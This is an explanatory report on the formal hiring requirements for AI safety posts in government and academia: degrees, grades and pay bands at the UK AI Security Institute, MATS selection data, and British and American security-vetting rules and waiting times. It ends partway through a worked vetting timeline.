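# Credential Requirements for AI Safety Jobs in Governments and Universities

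## What formal hiring requirements are and whom they affect in AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Much of it takes place in AI companies and small non-profits, which can hire more or less whom they like. Governments have also hired for it since 2023, but they and universities rarely have that freedom. Their applicants face credential requirements, which are formal conditions, such as a diploma, an exam result or a security clearance, that apply regardless of demonstrated skill.

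Formal hiring requirements strongly affect AI safety because few universities offer a degree in it. Many people in the field are community-trained researchers, who learned the work through fellowships, online courses, mentoring and independent projects instead of a degree in the subject.

### How the field hired before governments arrived

For most of its history, AI safety had few employers and no standard route into the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000, did much of the early theoretical work, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky did not attend high school or university. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. OpenAI and DeepMind built their own safety teams.

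Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, interviewed a group of early researchers about their career paths. All had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often computer science or mathematics. Three had left a PhD, and almost all the others had finished one or were working on one. Interviews like these cannot give reliable percentages, but they suggest that the field still drew mostly on people with long academic training, despite its loose hiring requirements.

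As more people wanted to join, the field began to train and screen newcomers itself. The best-documented fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a round in which 63 of 429 applicants got in. Each mentor set questions and tasks, and acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. The organisers also bought programming tests from an outside company, but could fund them for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. They told candidates that the ideal fellow had postgraduate-level research experience and knew roughly what one introductory alignment course teaches. Some mentors accepted engineering experience instead, and people who did not meet these criteria could still apply.

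By summer 2026, about 2,200 people were competing for some 120 MATS places, and selection had become more formal. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, a language model screened out weak applications and graded the rest against rubrics, and mentors then ranked about 600 applicants. The score for experimental research was weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills, with no separate term for a degree. It discounted research experience outside the mentor's topic, counting directly relevant experience in full, adjacent experience at 0.85 and distant experience at 0.60.

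Employers outside government look for similar things. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit with a large job board, surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations (*Survey results*, 2025). Respondents recommended BlueDot's online courses and half a dozen fellowships, including MATS. Several said that a course or fellowship gives a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI to get hired, except in technical research. Respondents also put great weight on published work, which lets an employer see what a person can do. These are stated preferences, and nobody checked them against actual hires.

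Informal hiring also has its credentials. In an unsigned analysis of its selection data, MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped an applicant more than any other type of reference. When MATS surveyed 123 of its alumni in 2025 about what the fellowship had given them, 32 named better research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The survey was voluntary and drew the more engaged and successful alumni. Even so, a fellowship clearly works as a qualification among employers who know it, though civil-service rules seldom recognise it.

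### Governments and universities as employers

Governments began setting up AI safety bodies in 2023. Britain created a taskforce on advanced AI that year and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. It is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States announced a counterpart the same month, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024. Demand for workers in the wider field also grew. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that the number of AI job adverts on its board rose through 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025.

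Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) gives the fullest count of who was hiring. The postings appeared on the board between March 2023 and March 2026. Public institutions placed 386 and universities 229, together about 17% of the total and close to the 645 from the large AI developers. UK AISI alone placed 215 of the 386, so its hiring rules apply to more than half of the public-sector openings in this dataset.

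A third of UK AISI's adverts called for software engineering, compared with 20 of the other 171 public-sector adverts, so people whose strength is building software have few government employers to choose from. Among academic adverts, 86% asked for research skills. These counts are imperfect because many organisations fill posts without advertising, some advertise the same post twice, and the adverts came from one job board that listed only roles it considered high-impact.

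MATS's *Summer 2026* lists UK AISI among the groups whose researchers mentor its fellows. A government institute therefore helps train people whom it must later treat like any other applicant under its own recruitment procedure.

### Four kinds of hurdle

An eligibility floor is a yes-or-no condition that an application must meet to be considered. Common floors are a degree of a certain level or length, citizenship, and a minimum number of years of experience. An official who knows nothing about AI can easily check them against documents. Strength elsewhere cannot make up for failing one, so a candidate who would have ranked first is rejected before anybody reads their work. Small differences in wording matter a great deal, because "a degree or equivalent experience" leaves room for judgement that "a completed university course of at least three years" does not.

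Ranked selection compares the applicants who remain. It can use a written exam, a statement that assessors mark against criteria, a practical task, or an interview in which a panel asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers. A candidate can do well and still be rejected, because the outcome depends on who else applied. MATS ranks applicants too, but public bodies must also publish their criteria beforehand, keep their marks and justify the result if somebody complains.

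Security vetting is a government's check of a person's background before giving them access to secrets. Investigators look at matters such as identity, criminal record, finances, foreign ties and past residence, but not competence. They usually start after the selection panel has chosen a candidate, who may then wait a long time to start work or lose the job for reasons the government will not fully explain.

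A grade is a rank in a public service that sets a post's seniority, its pay range, and the education and experience it requires. Two people who run the same tests on the same AI model can be at different grades because one of them has a master's degree. The other can still be hired but may be unable to accept the lower salary. Where a grade requires a degree, grading becomes an eligibility floor, and an applicant without the degree cannot take the post even if the employer wants to hire them at that pay.

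### Why public bodies use them

Most of these requirements rest on the merit principle, the rule that public posts go to the best candidate judged against published criteria in an open contest. The principle developed as a defence against patronage. In the early nineteenth century, British officials often owed their posts to family or political connections. The Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854 proposed open competitive examinations instead. American presidents rewarded supporters with federal jobs. After a disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield in 1881, Congress passed the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced competitive examinations for part of the federal service. Britain's Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 still requires selection on merit through fair and open competition for most civil-service posts.

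In this tradition, hiring through references is a problem for a field so small that assessors and applicants can be friends. Rocket and colleagues estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers in the winter of 2023–24. One MATS mentor who had friends among the applicants scored every applicant in a spreadsheet, at the organisers' request, to avoid a conflict of interest. The mentor later complained that this took a lot of time and brought little benefit. A public body has to score every applicant for every post, because it spends public money and owes equal treatment to applicants who know nobody.

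Legal risk also gives recruiters a reason to rely on formal requirements. A rejected applicant to the British civil service can complain to the Civil Service Commission, and a rejected candidate for an EU post can go to the EU courts. If the recruiter turned the person down for lack of a diploma, the advert and the application form are enough to justify the decision. If the recruiter judged a portfolio of research code to be weak, somebody has to defend that judgement, perhaps years later. Permanent officials are also hard to dismiss, so recruiters have more reason to avoid a bad hire.

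But the law can also count against degree requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company whose high-school diploma requirement disproportionately excluded Black workers and had not been shown to relate to job performance. The merit principle doesn't require diplomas either, since a practical test with published marking criteria satisfies it just as well. The case for requiring a degree is that the rule is cheap to apply and that degrees are believed to predict performance. Governments have begun to test that belief by dropping the rule.

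Testing skill directly is not an easy alternative to requiring a degree. The MATS fellowship found that, across three cohorts, results on its programming test predicted who was admitted but had no relation to mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. These relationships are weak partly because only admitted fellows were rated, and they resemble one another more than the applicants did. Still, a public body that replaced its degree rule with a test would have to show that the test was valid.

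### What degrees AI safety researchers have

The most detailed recent figures cover people who applied to or entered MATS. Good figures on the whole workforce would need a sample of employed researchers. The table shows figures from Rocket and colleagues for the fellows admitted in winter 2023–24, and MATS data for two later groups of applicants.

| Group | Number | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate |
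|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 3% | 38% | 30% | 28% |
| Applicants, cohort 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Applicants, cohort 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% |

The figures for fellows include students under the degree they were still working towards. Almost half of the fellows were students, and only 10% had finished a PhD. Two fellows (3%) had no college education.

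MATS reports that 35% of applicants to its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, have a bachelor's degree, 32% a master's and 8% a doctorate. These shares add up to 75% because the chart leaves out applicants with no recorded education, who may include many of the PhDs. In MATS's table, the bachelor's share fell from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28% over the four cohorts with nearly complete data. Any trend is therefore towards more formal education, although MATS's commentary describes a slow drift towards less credentialed applicants and a growing share of bachelor's degrees.

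Subject to those limits, a bachelor's requirement would have excluded about 2% of applicants to MATS's cohort 9, a master's requirement 37%, and a PhD requirement more than 70%. So the typical community-trained researcher has a degree, though often only a bachelor's or one in a related subject. People without degrees may also be scarce in this data because they never applied, perhaps put off by the advice about postgraduate research. MATS says that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, so its intake is a reasonable guide to the field's newer members but a poor guide to people who entered by other routes.

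Experience rules could exclude more people than degree rules do. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. Many of them would lack the experience for a government post that requires several years of specialised work. However, the sample probably skews towards the young and the informally trained, because almost all respondents came through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular among AI safety researchers.

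### Three applicants

Three invented people will go through each of the hiring systems that follow.

Applicant A finished secondary school, has no degree, and has four years of paid experience in safety research and engineering. A small non-profit could read A's code, call a former colleague and make an offer the same week. An employer that requires a degree without exception must reject A. Where experience can replace a degree, A has more of it than the other two applicants, but an official must agree that it counts.

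Applicant B has a three-year degree in computer science, completed a safety fellowship and has done research for the three years since. B is close to what the field's own programmes try to produce. B is still likely to have trouble over whether a three-year degree is long enough, whether a fellowship counts as work or as study, and which job grade B qualifies for as a result.

Applicant C has a PhD in machine learning, one year of work experience since then, and no safety research. C meets nearly any education requirement. Under the MATS formula, C's research would probably count as adjacent and be marked down. A public pay scale may still place C above B for a job that B already knows how to do.

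Citizenship is a separate question in each case, since a nationality rule can exclude any of the three whatever is on their CV. Such a rule can also considerably reduce the number of candidates. The heads of organisations who responded to 80,000 Hours listed European citizens with knowledge of AI among the people they find hardest to hire.

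## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring researchers as civil servants

UK AISI has always belonged to a government department, so the researchers it employs are civil servants, recruited under the same law as other civil servants. It was first part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

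Even so, the institute hires more like an AI safety non-profit than an ordinary ministry. None of the six adverts compared below, dated October 2025 to August 2026, required a degree. The law allows this, but pay has been a harder problem.

### The merit rule and the grades

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 contains the merit rule and requires the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, to interpret it. The Commission does so in its *Recruitment Principles 2018*, which departments must follow. Besides selecting on merit, departments must assess candidates without bias (fairness) and advertise posts publicly with enough information for people to decide whether to apply (openness).

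The merit rule does not prescribe a diploma or an exam. The Civil Service Commission calls itself a guardian "of principles and not of processes", so a department can choose a coding test, an essay or an interview if it publishes its criteria and applies them to everybody. A commissioner chairs the competition for senior posts, according to *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, which Owen wrote as the Commission's interim chief executive. Departments can make some appointments, such as short-term ones, outside the merit rule. The institute takes on some people through secondments and consulting contracts.

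The standard civil service grades run from Administrative Assistant and Administrative Officer through Executive Officer, Higher Executive Officer and Senior Executive Officer to Grade 7 and Grade 6. Above them is the Senior Civil Service, which begins at deputy director. Each department sets its own pay bands for the grades below the Senior Civil Service. Individual job adverts set the hiring criteria, so a grade does not generally carry a degree requirement. The grade does determine pay, and a band designed for administrators is far below what an AI company offers a good machine-learning researcher.

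### A salary in two parts

The institute deals with this by placing technical staff on its own levels, numbered 3 to 7, and splitting each salary into two parts. The base salary follows a civil-service pay band, and the rest is a "technical talent allowance". Staff receive both parts in their monthly pay and can spend the allowance as they like.

The UK government's Digital, Data and Technology (DDaT) pay framework allows software developers and data specialists to be paid more than other staff of their grade. UK AISI keeps its research posts outside the framework because it says they need deep expertise in frontier AI. The table compares pay in an October 2025 advert with pay in its *Expression of Interest*, an invitation to researchers in the control and forensics of AI agents, as it stood in August 2026.

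| Level | Base, October 2025 | Base, August 2026 | Allowance, August 2026 | Total at both dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

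Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the five levels use four pay bands. These are probably the bands from Higher Executive Officer to Grade 6, although the adverts do not match levels to grades.

Between October 2025 and August 2026, the base salary for a Level 7 researcher rose by £5,835, or 8.5%, but the allowance fell by the same amount, so advertised pay stayed at £145,000. In October 2025 the base was £68,770 and the allowance was £76,230. An advert that closed in June 2026 gave £71,525 and £73,475, and by August the figures were £74,605 and £70,395.

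The only gain was in the pension. The employer contributes 28.97% of the base salary, which came to £19,923 in October 2025 and £21,613 in August 2026. If the whole £145,000 counted, the contribution would be about £42,000. Applicants comparing offers should check which salary figure the contribution is based on, because the institute's adverts have been inconsistent. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, an April 2026 listing on the job site Jobs Go Public, gave a contribution of £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, which is 28.97% of the full salary. On the base alone it would be £12,311.

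The split lets the institute pay a researcher £145,000 without changing anyone else's pay band, which is harder to do on the fixed EU pay scales that apply to the AI Office in Brussels.

### From application to offer

The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes the hiring process for technical posts. Applicants send a CV and a short written statement, which the institute's talent team checks against the essential criteria in the advert. Those who meet the criteria take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. Two to four interviews follow, including a conversation with the institute's leaders. The institute adjusts the sequence to the role and the candidate.

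An AI Security Institute advert for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on the team that studies whether people can still monitor AI models reliably lists six possible hiring stages: a CV review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. Applicants for non-technical posts send a CV and have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. They don't have to use the STAR format (situation, task, action, result) that many civil-service candidates rehearse.

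The merit rule gives applicants some protection against unlisted credential requirements. Several adverts include a notice that, under the Commission's rules, the listed criteria are the only selection criteria. If a doctorate is not on the list, a panel that rejected someone for lacking one would be using an unpublished criterion, and the candidate could complain to the department and then to the Commission. However, a panel can still treat a PhD as good evidence of a listed criterion, such as a strong research background.

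Candidates who meet the standard but are not offered the job may stay on file for 12 months, and the department may offer them a similar post, possibly at a lower grade. People who fail the first sift get no feedback. Applicants may use AI tools to prepare an application, but every example must be true and come from their own experience.

A successful candidate then goes through a criminal-record check, the basic identity and employment check used across government, and a search of a database of people dismissed for fraud against the state. Some posts also require security vetting. Outsiders don't know whether the coding tests pick better researchers, but the question is worth asking because the MATS programming test has a weak record.

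### What counts in place of a degree

Three of the six adverts in the table were mentioned above: the one for a research scientist, the one for the team that studies monitoring, and the expression of interest. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute also sought a research lead to track progress towards artificial general intelligence. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* was for a new team that works out how AI agents could cause harm, and *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI* advertised a job building tests of AI hacking skill.

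| Post | Date | Degree | Evidence the institute wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | October 2025 | Desirable: bachelor's or master's in AI, or equivalent professional experience; PhD "not necessary" | Track record in relevant research |
| Agent risk modelling | Closed March 2026 | None listed | Published research or substantial written analysis |
| Research scientist | April 2026 | None listed | Peer-reviewed papers, technical reports or equivalent outputs |
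| Cyber security researcher | April 2026 | None listed | Strong Python and practical experience in cyber security |
| Monitoring and transparency | Closed June 2026 | None listed | Technical publications, blog posts or other publicly visible work |
| Agent control and forensics | August 2026 | None listed | Hands-on AI research experience |

Only one advert in the table mentions a degree, which it lists as desirable and replaceable by experience. In the other adverts, equivalence concerns the applicant's work rather than their degree. Applicants for the research scientist post had to show "evidence of research excellence", and a technical report could serve as well as a journal article. The June 2026 posts accepted a blog post, and the cyber security post required no publications.

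The June advert also listed training "through the MATS program or similar" as useful but not required for research scientists, although the civil service usually disregards fellowships. The institute encouraged applicants who were unsure whether they met the criteria to apply anyway.

These rules are still demanding, and most of them reward work that an outsider can read. A researcher who spent three years writing confidential reports for a company, or maintaining private code at a non-profit, may be very good but have little to show. Whoever sifts the applications also has to decide what counts as "equivalent". A doctorate and two conference papers are familiar evidence, but the sifter has to read a blog post to judge its quality. People without degrees can be hired because there is no degree rule, but the adverts don't show how many are.

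### Nationality

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Applicants for policy, operations and other non-technical posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or settled status under the scheme for EU citizens who lived in Britain before it left the EU.

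The April 2026 listings on Jobs Go Public did not fit this policy. Both were for technical posts, but the research scientist advert ruled out visa sponsorship for that campaign and used the standard civil-service nationality list, which covers UK and Irish nationals, Commonwealth nationals who already have the right to work in the UK, and certain EU, European Economic Area, Swiss and Turkish nationals. An American machine-learning researcher with no right to work in Britain could have applied for the June post but not the April one, though both were at the same institute and on the same pay scale. The April wording may have been standard DSIT text, or that campaign may have been narrower. In either case, applicants have to rely on the advert rather than the careers page.

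The wider nationality rule affects who the institute can hire. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break AI models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who attended Harvard and chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. But the rule does not help a new arrival if the post also requires a clearance that depends on years of UK residence.

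### Who works there

A New York Times report, online at the Indian Express by May 2026, put the AI Security Institute's staff at roughly 100, drawn from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In June the institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The two figures probably cover different groups of staff, and they are too close in time to show growth.

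The institute's 215 adverts on the 80,000 Hours job board come to about two for each technical member of staff it reported in June. Some adverts were repeats or for non-technical posts, and the institute was growing from nothing, so the ratio does not measure how often people left.

The institute says its technical staff come from leading industry, academic and non-profit laboratories, and that its other teams include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community. These descriptions list former employers rather than degrees, so they don't show whether anyone without a degree has been hired. In June the interim director was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and holds a doctorate. Both had more formal education than the institute's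 job adverts require.

### Hiring in late 2026

By the autumn, the AI Security Institute had few openings. On 12 October its job board carried eight listings, at least four of which were expressions of interest, including one for Research Director. For these, the institute keeps applicants' details and contacts them if a suitable post opens there or in a related government team. The actual vacancies were for experienced people, including a senior software engineer for chemical and biological risks and a leader for the work on agent risk.

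According to the careers page on 23 November, the institute had no open technical roles. The page carried one advert for a Workplace Technology Engineer, who would work on the institute's internal technology. It still placed the institute in DSIT four months after the department ended, so it may also have omitted vacancies. The reason recruitment had slowed is unclear.

Lack of money is an unlikely reason. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. On 24 October the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which could lead to new posts.

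The leadership had also changed quickly. Henry de Zoete had become director by 7 September, when Byrne (2026) addressed him by that title in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. At the end of September, Leung gave up her post as chief technology officer for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June, but the November careers page called him the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal a former research director. By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

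### Pay exceptions, turnover and ministers

Grades exist partly so that people of the same rank earn similar amounts, and the technical allowance undermines this. A Level 7 researcher earns almost twice the £74,605 base. A policy official on the same base gets no technical allowance, even if they won an equally hard competition and advise ministers on the same AI models. The institute may also draw AI specialists away from departments that cannot pay an allowance.

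The argument for the allowance is that without it the institute would offer its most senior researchers £74,605 and lose most of them to companies. The exception is also narrow. It affects what the winner of a competition earns but not who wins, so it seems consistent with the merit principle. It does not resolve the policy official's complaint about fairness between colleagues, which the Commission's principles do not settle.

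High pay does not guarantee that people stay. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, warned after the end of DSIT that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. Replacing staff is harder for a public body than for a company, because filling a permanent post normally requires a new advert, competition and checks. However, people who leave often continue to use their expertise in the field. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, who now mentors safety researchers at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit. The institute's leaving rate is not published, so outsiders cannot tell whether it loses people faster than comparable laboratories.

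Ministers set the institute's purpose, which determines the researchers it needs. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and announced a new team on criminal misuse. This gave specialists in algorithmic discrimination less reason to apply, however strong their credentials. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes an institute in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

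The merit rule gives some protection here. A minister can rename the institute or move it to another department, but cannot give its research posts to allies without an open competition or a permitted exception. Closeness to ministers also gives researchers an audience. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham cited his conversations with the institute in a warning about AI systems that improve themselves, and asked it to publish its briefing letter to him. Still, the public saw that letter because the prime minister wanted it published, and an institute that depended less on him could have decided to release it itself.

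### The three applicants

Applicant A, who has no degree and four years of paid safety work, could have applied for all six posts. The institute's published hiring stages don't include a call to a former colleague, so A needs work that the sifters can see. If A's best code is private, A could show that skill in the skills assessments, but only if the application reaches that stage. The engineering and cyber security posts would suit A better than the research scientist post, which asked for evidence of research excellence.

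Applicant B, with a three-year degree, a fellowship and three years of research, fits the June 2026 advert very well. Because the advert set no minimum number of years, it doesn't matter how long the degree took or whether the fellowship counts as work or study. The institute expected to hire for that team at Level 4 (£85,000 to £95,000), with Level 5 possible for exceptional candidates.

Applicant C's PhD carries no weight by itself, but the papers from it count as a track record. The June advert welcomed research in fields adjacent to AI safety, so C would do better here than under the MATS formula. However, research scientists needed hands-on research experience with large language models, and a doctorate in another branch of machine learning might not provide that. C could also be placed below B on the pay scale, since the institute sets pay by role and relevant experience, with no separate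 step for a doctorate.

Any of the three could be American and still qualify for most of the technical posts, but would have to meet the civil-service nationality rules to take a policy post. The October 2025 research lead also needed a security clearance that requires at least two years of UK residence.

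## Security vetting: residence, nationality and waiting time

Some government AI posts require security vetting, in which officers assess whether somebody could bribe, blackmail or pressure the candidate. Because the field recruits internationally, the hardest conditions to meet are the British requirement for years of residence and the American requirement for citizenship.

### The British levels

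Every civil servant and government contractor goes through the Baseline Personnel Security Standard. The employer confirms the person's identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions (those the law still requires people to disclose). According to the government guide *National security vetting*, this is not a formal clearance, but it is enough for work on information classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest level. Even this check can take longer for a newcomer to the UK. Under the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), departments must look into time abroad totalling six months or more in the previous three years, and may ask for a police certificate from the other country.

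The three main clearances above the baseline are the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). The table uses the residence figures that AISI gives its applicants.

| Level | What it opens | What it adds to the level before | Usual UK residence | Review at least every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | Public figures, sites or information that terrorists could target or use | Security questionnaire, full criminal record, MI5 records | 2 years or more | 10 years |
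| SC | Regular access to SECRET material, occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | Credit and financial history | 2 years or more | 10 years |
| DV | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Full review of finances, long interview, interviews with referees | 10 years or more | 7 years |

An employer has to sponsor a clearance application and confirm that the post needs it. The candidate then fills in a questionnaire, and United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, compares the answers with police, MI5 and other records. The searches can include the candidate's partner, parents and people who share their home. DV candidates also have an interview of about three hours. It covers family, money, drug use, foreign travel, hobbies and general political views, according to UKSV's guide for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. Most embarrassing admissions do not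 harm an application, but UKSV may refuse or withdraw a clearance if the candidate lies.

Community-trained researchers can publish a paper or practise for a coding test before applying for a job, but the sponsorship rule means they cannot get cleared in advance. The clearance also belongs to the sponsor, although a new employer may be able to use the old record.

UKSV or the department that needs the clearance decides whether to grant it. Refused candidates are told why where possible, but a new employer has no legal duty to explain a refusal on security grounds. Employees and contractors can appeal inside the organisation and then to an independent panel. Applicants without a job offer cannot appeal, so they have much less protection against an unfair refusal than the merit rule gives them against unfair selection.

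### Residence and nationality

The residence figures follow from how the checks work. UKSV searches mainly British records, and somebody who arrived last year hardly appears in them, so a search that finds nothing proves little. Under Cabinet Office policy, a lack of UK residence does not necessarily rule a person out, and officials must consider what they can check. The policy gives a range of 3 to 10 years' residence depending on the level, so AISI's two years for CTC and SC is slightly more generous.

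Employers can be stricter than the policy. Asked about recruits from Pakistan, India and Nigeria, the Ministry of Defence said the Royal Navy itself had decided not to accept applications from people without enough UK residence.

The government's *Vetting explained* says vetting officers may also need to understand a candidate's nationality and overseas ties, especially to countries with which Britain has difficult relations. The guide, updated in October 2025, says relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals. However, even when a post is open to other nationalities, vetting officers must still accept the candidate's foreign ties.

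### How long British vetting takes

UKSV's last published targets were to finish 85% of CTC and SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that UKSV finished only 7% of DV cases on time in April 2022, and 15% of CTC and SC cases in September. By November 2022 these figures had risen to 54% for DV and 36% for CTC and SC.

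UKSV then hired more staff and cleared the backlog. In *Vetting better*, its chief executive, Dreghorn (2024), wrote that demand had risen by around 60% while staffing was 32% below the number needed. She reported that processing times for every clearance were back within agreed levels by May 2024.

The government has since declined to give actual times. In November 2025 an MP asked for the average at each level, and the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied only that UKSV was meeting its agreed targets (reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Vetting*, 2025). A week later he gave much the same answer when asked what share of CTC and SC cases were finished within 25 days (reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, 2025). In April 2026 he added that detailed performance data could prejudice national security (Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, 2026). UKSV reviews its targets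 regularly, so 25 and 95 days may no longer be the targets.

The security argument for withholding average vetting times is not very convincing, because Australia publishes them. AGSVA, the Australian government's vetting agency, reported averages of 21 days for its basic clearance (target 20) and 70 days for the next level (target 70) over the 12 months to late November 2026.

A department can also add its own stage after UKSV has finished. For example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) decides on DV cases in its industry once UKSV has investigated them. ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024) reports that its stage took 38 days on average over the latest year, compared with an average of 12 days since 2013.

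### Secret and Top Secret in the United States

The two main American clearances are Secret and Top Secret. Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, generally limits them to US citizens. As in Britain, a person needs a sponsor, either a federal agency or a contractor approved for classified work. The candidate completes a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts and finances, and in most cases the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) investigates. Investigators rely mainly on records for Secret, and for Top Secret they also interview the candidate and people who know them. An adjudicator then decides whether the findings are acceptable. An agency can grant interim access, which shortens the wait for straightforward cases.

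Security vetting considers a person's origins even if they are a citizen. RAND, a research organisation, studied a newer system that checks clearance holders continuously, and expected adjudicators to remain as interested in national origin and financial status as before.

American timings are easier to find than British ones. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported DCSA figures showing that Top Secret cases took 227 days and Secret cases 156 in October to December 2025. Both figures cover contractors' staff and exclude the slowest tenth of cases, so a candidate with a complicated history abroad should expect to wait longer.

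Non-citizens can get only limited access to classified information. Under the 1995 order, an agency with compelling reasons may give a foreign national with special expertise access for one specific project. The information must be of a kind the United States would release to that person's own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. For contractors, this access goes no higher than Secret. Separate rules govern whether an agency may employ a non-citizen at all.

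### Which AI posts need which clearance

Some posts at AISI need no vetting beyond the baseline check, and applicants should look at each advert, according to its careers page. Requirements differ considerably at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, whose defence and national security programme works with government partners that impose their own restrictions. The table compares three of the Turing's 2026 adverts with AISI's October 2025 advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*.

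| Post | Clearance | Education | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, research on where AI is heading | SC, and willingness to undergo DV | None listed | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Turing, AI agents that protect infrastructure from hackers | SC | Master's or equivalent experience | £45,505–£51,241, 12 months |
| Turing, AI-enabled hacking techniques | DV | Certificates or practical experience accepted | £45,505–£51,465, two years |
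| Turing, senior research engineering in Cheltenham | DV, preferably already held | PhD or equivalent experience | £82,500, permanent |

The hacking post had loose educational rules but a strict security rule. A self-taught penetration tester with no degree could apply, but the cover letter had to include the applicant's nationality now and at birth, the country, county and town of birth, and confirmation of ten years' UK residence or an explanation. The Turing would not process an application without these details. The successful candidate also had to pass a pre-screening check by its government partners.

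The same advert warned that previous nationalities, foreign connections and place of birth can restrict who may do such work. Unlike length of residence, place of birth cannot be changed by waiting. The Turing was a little more flexible on residence than the ten-year question suggests. It described a typical requirement of 5 to 10 continuous years in the UK or a NATO country, depending on the level, so years in Germany might count but years in India would not.

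The Turing post in Cheltenham, where GCHQ has its headquarters, favoured applicants with current or recent DV and offered a clearance allowance on top of the salary. Cabinet Office policy is that employers should not expect applicants to hold a clearance already, except for urgent short-term posts. The Turing post did not require applicants to hold DV already, but its preference still gave an advantage to people from the armed forces, intelligence agencies and defence contractors, because few other employers could have sponsored their clearance.

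### A worked timeline

Suppose the three applicants all receive offers on 1 October 2026. Applicant A, who has no degree, has always lived in Britain. Applicant B came three years ago for a safety fellowship and stayed. Applicant C, who has the PhD, moved to London exactly one year ago. The table assumes that each employer applies AISI's usual residence figures, waits until the candidate meets them, and gets a decision within UKSV's last published target, counted in calendar days.

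| Applicant | Years in Britain | SC by | DV by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Since birth | 26 October 2026 | 4 January 2027 |
| B | 3 | 26 October 2026 | 4 January 2034 |
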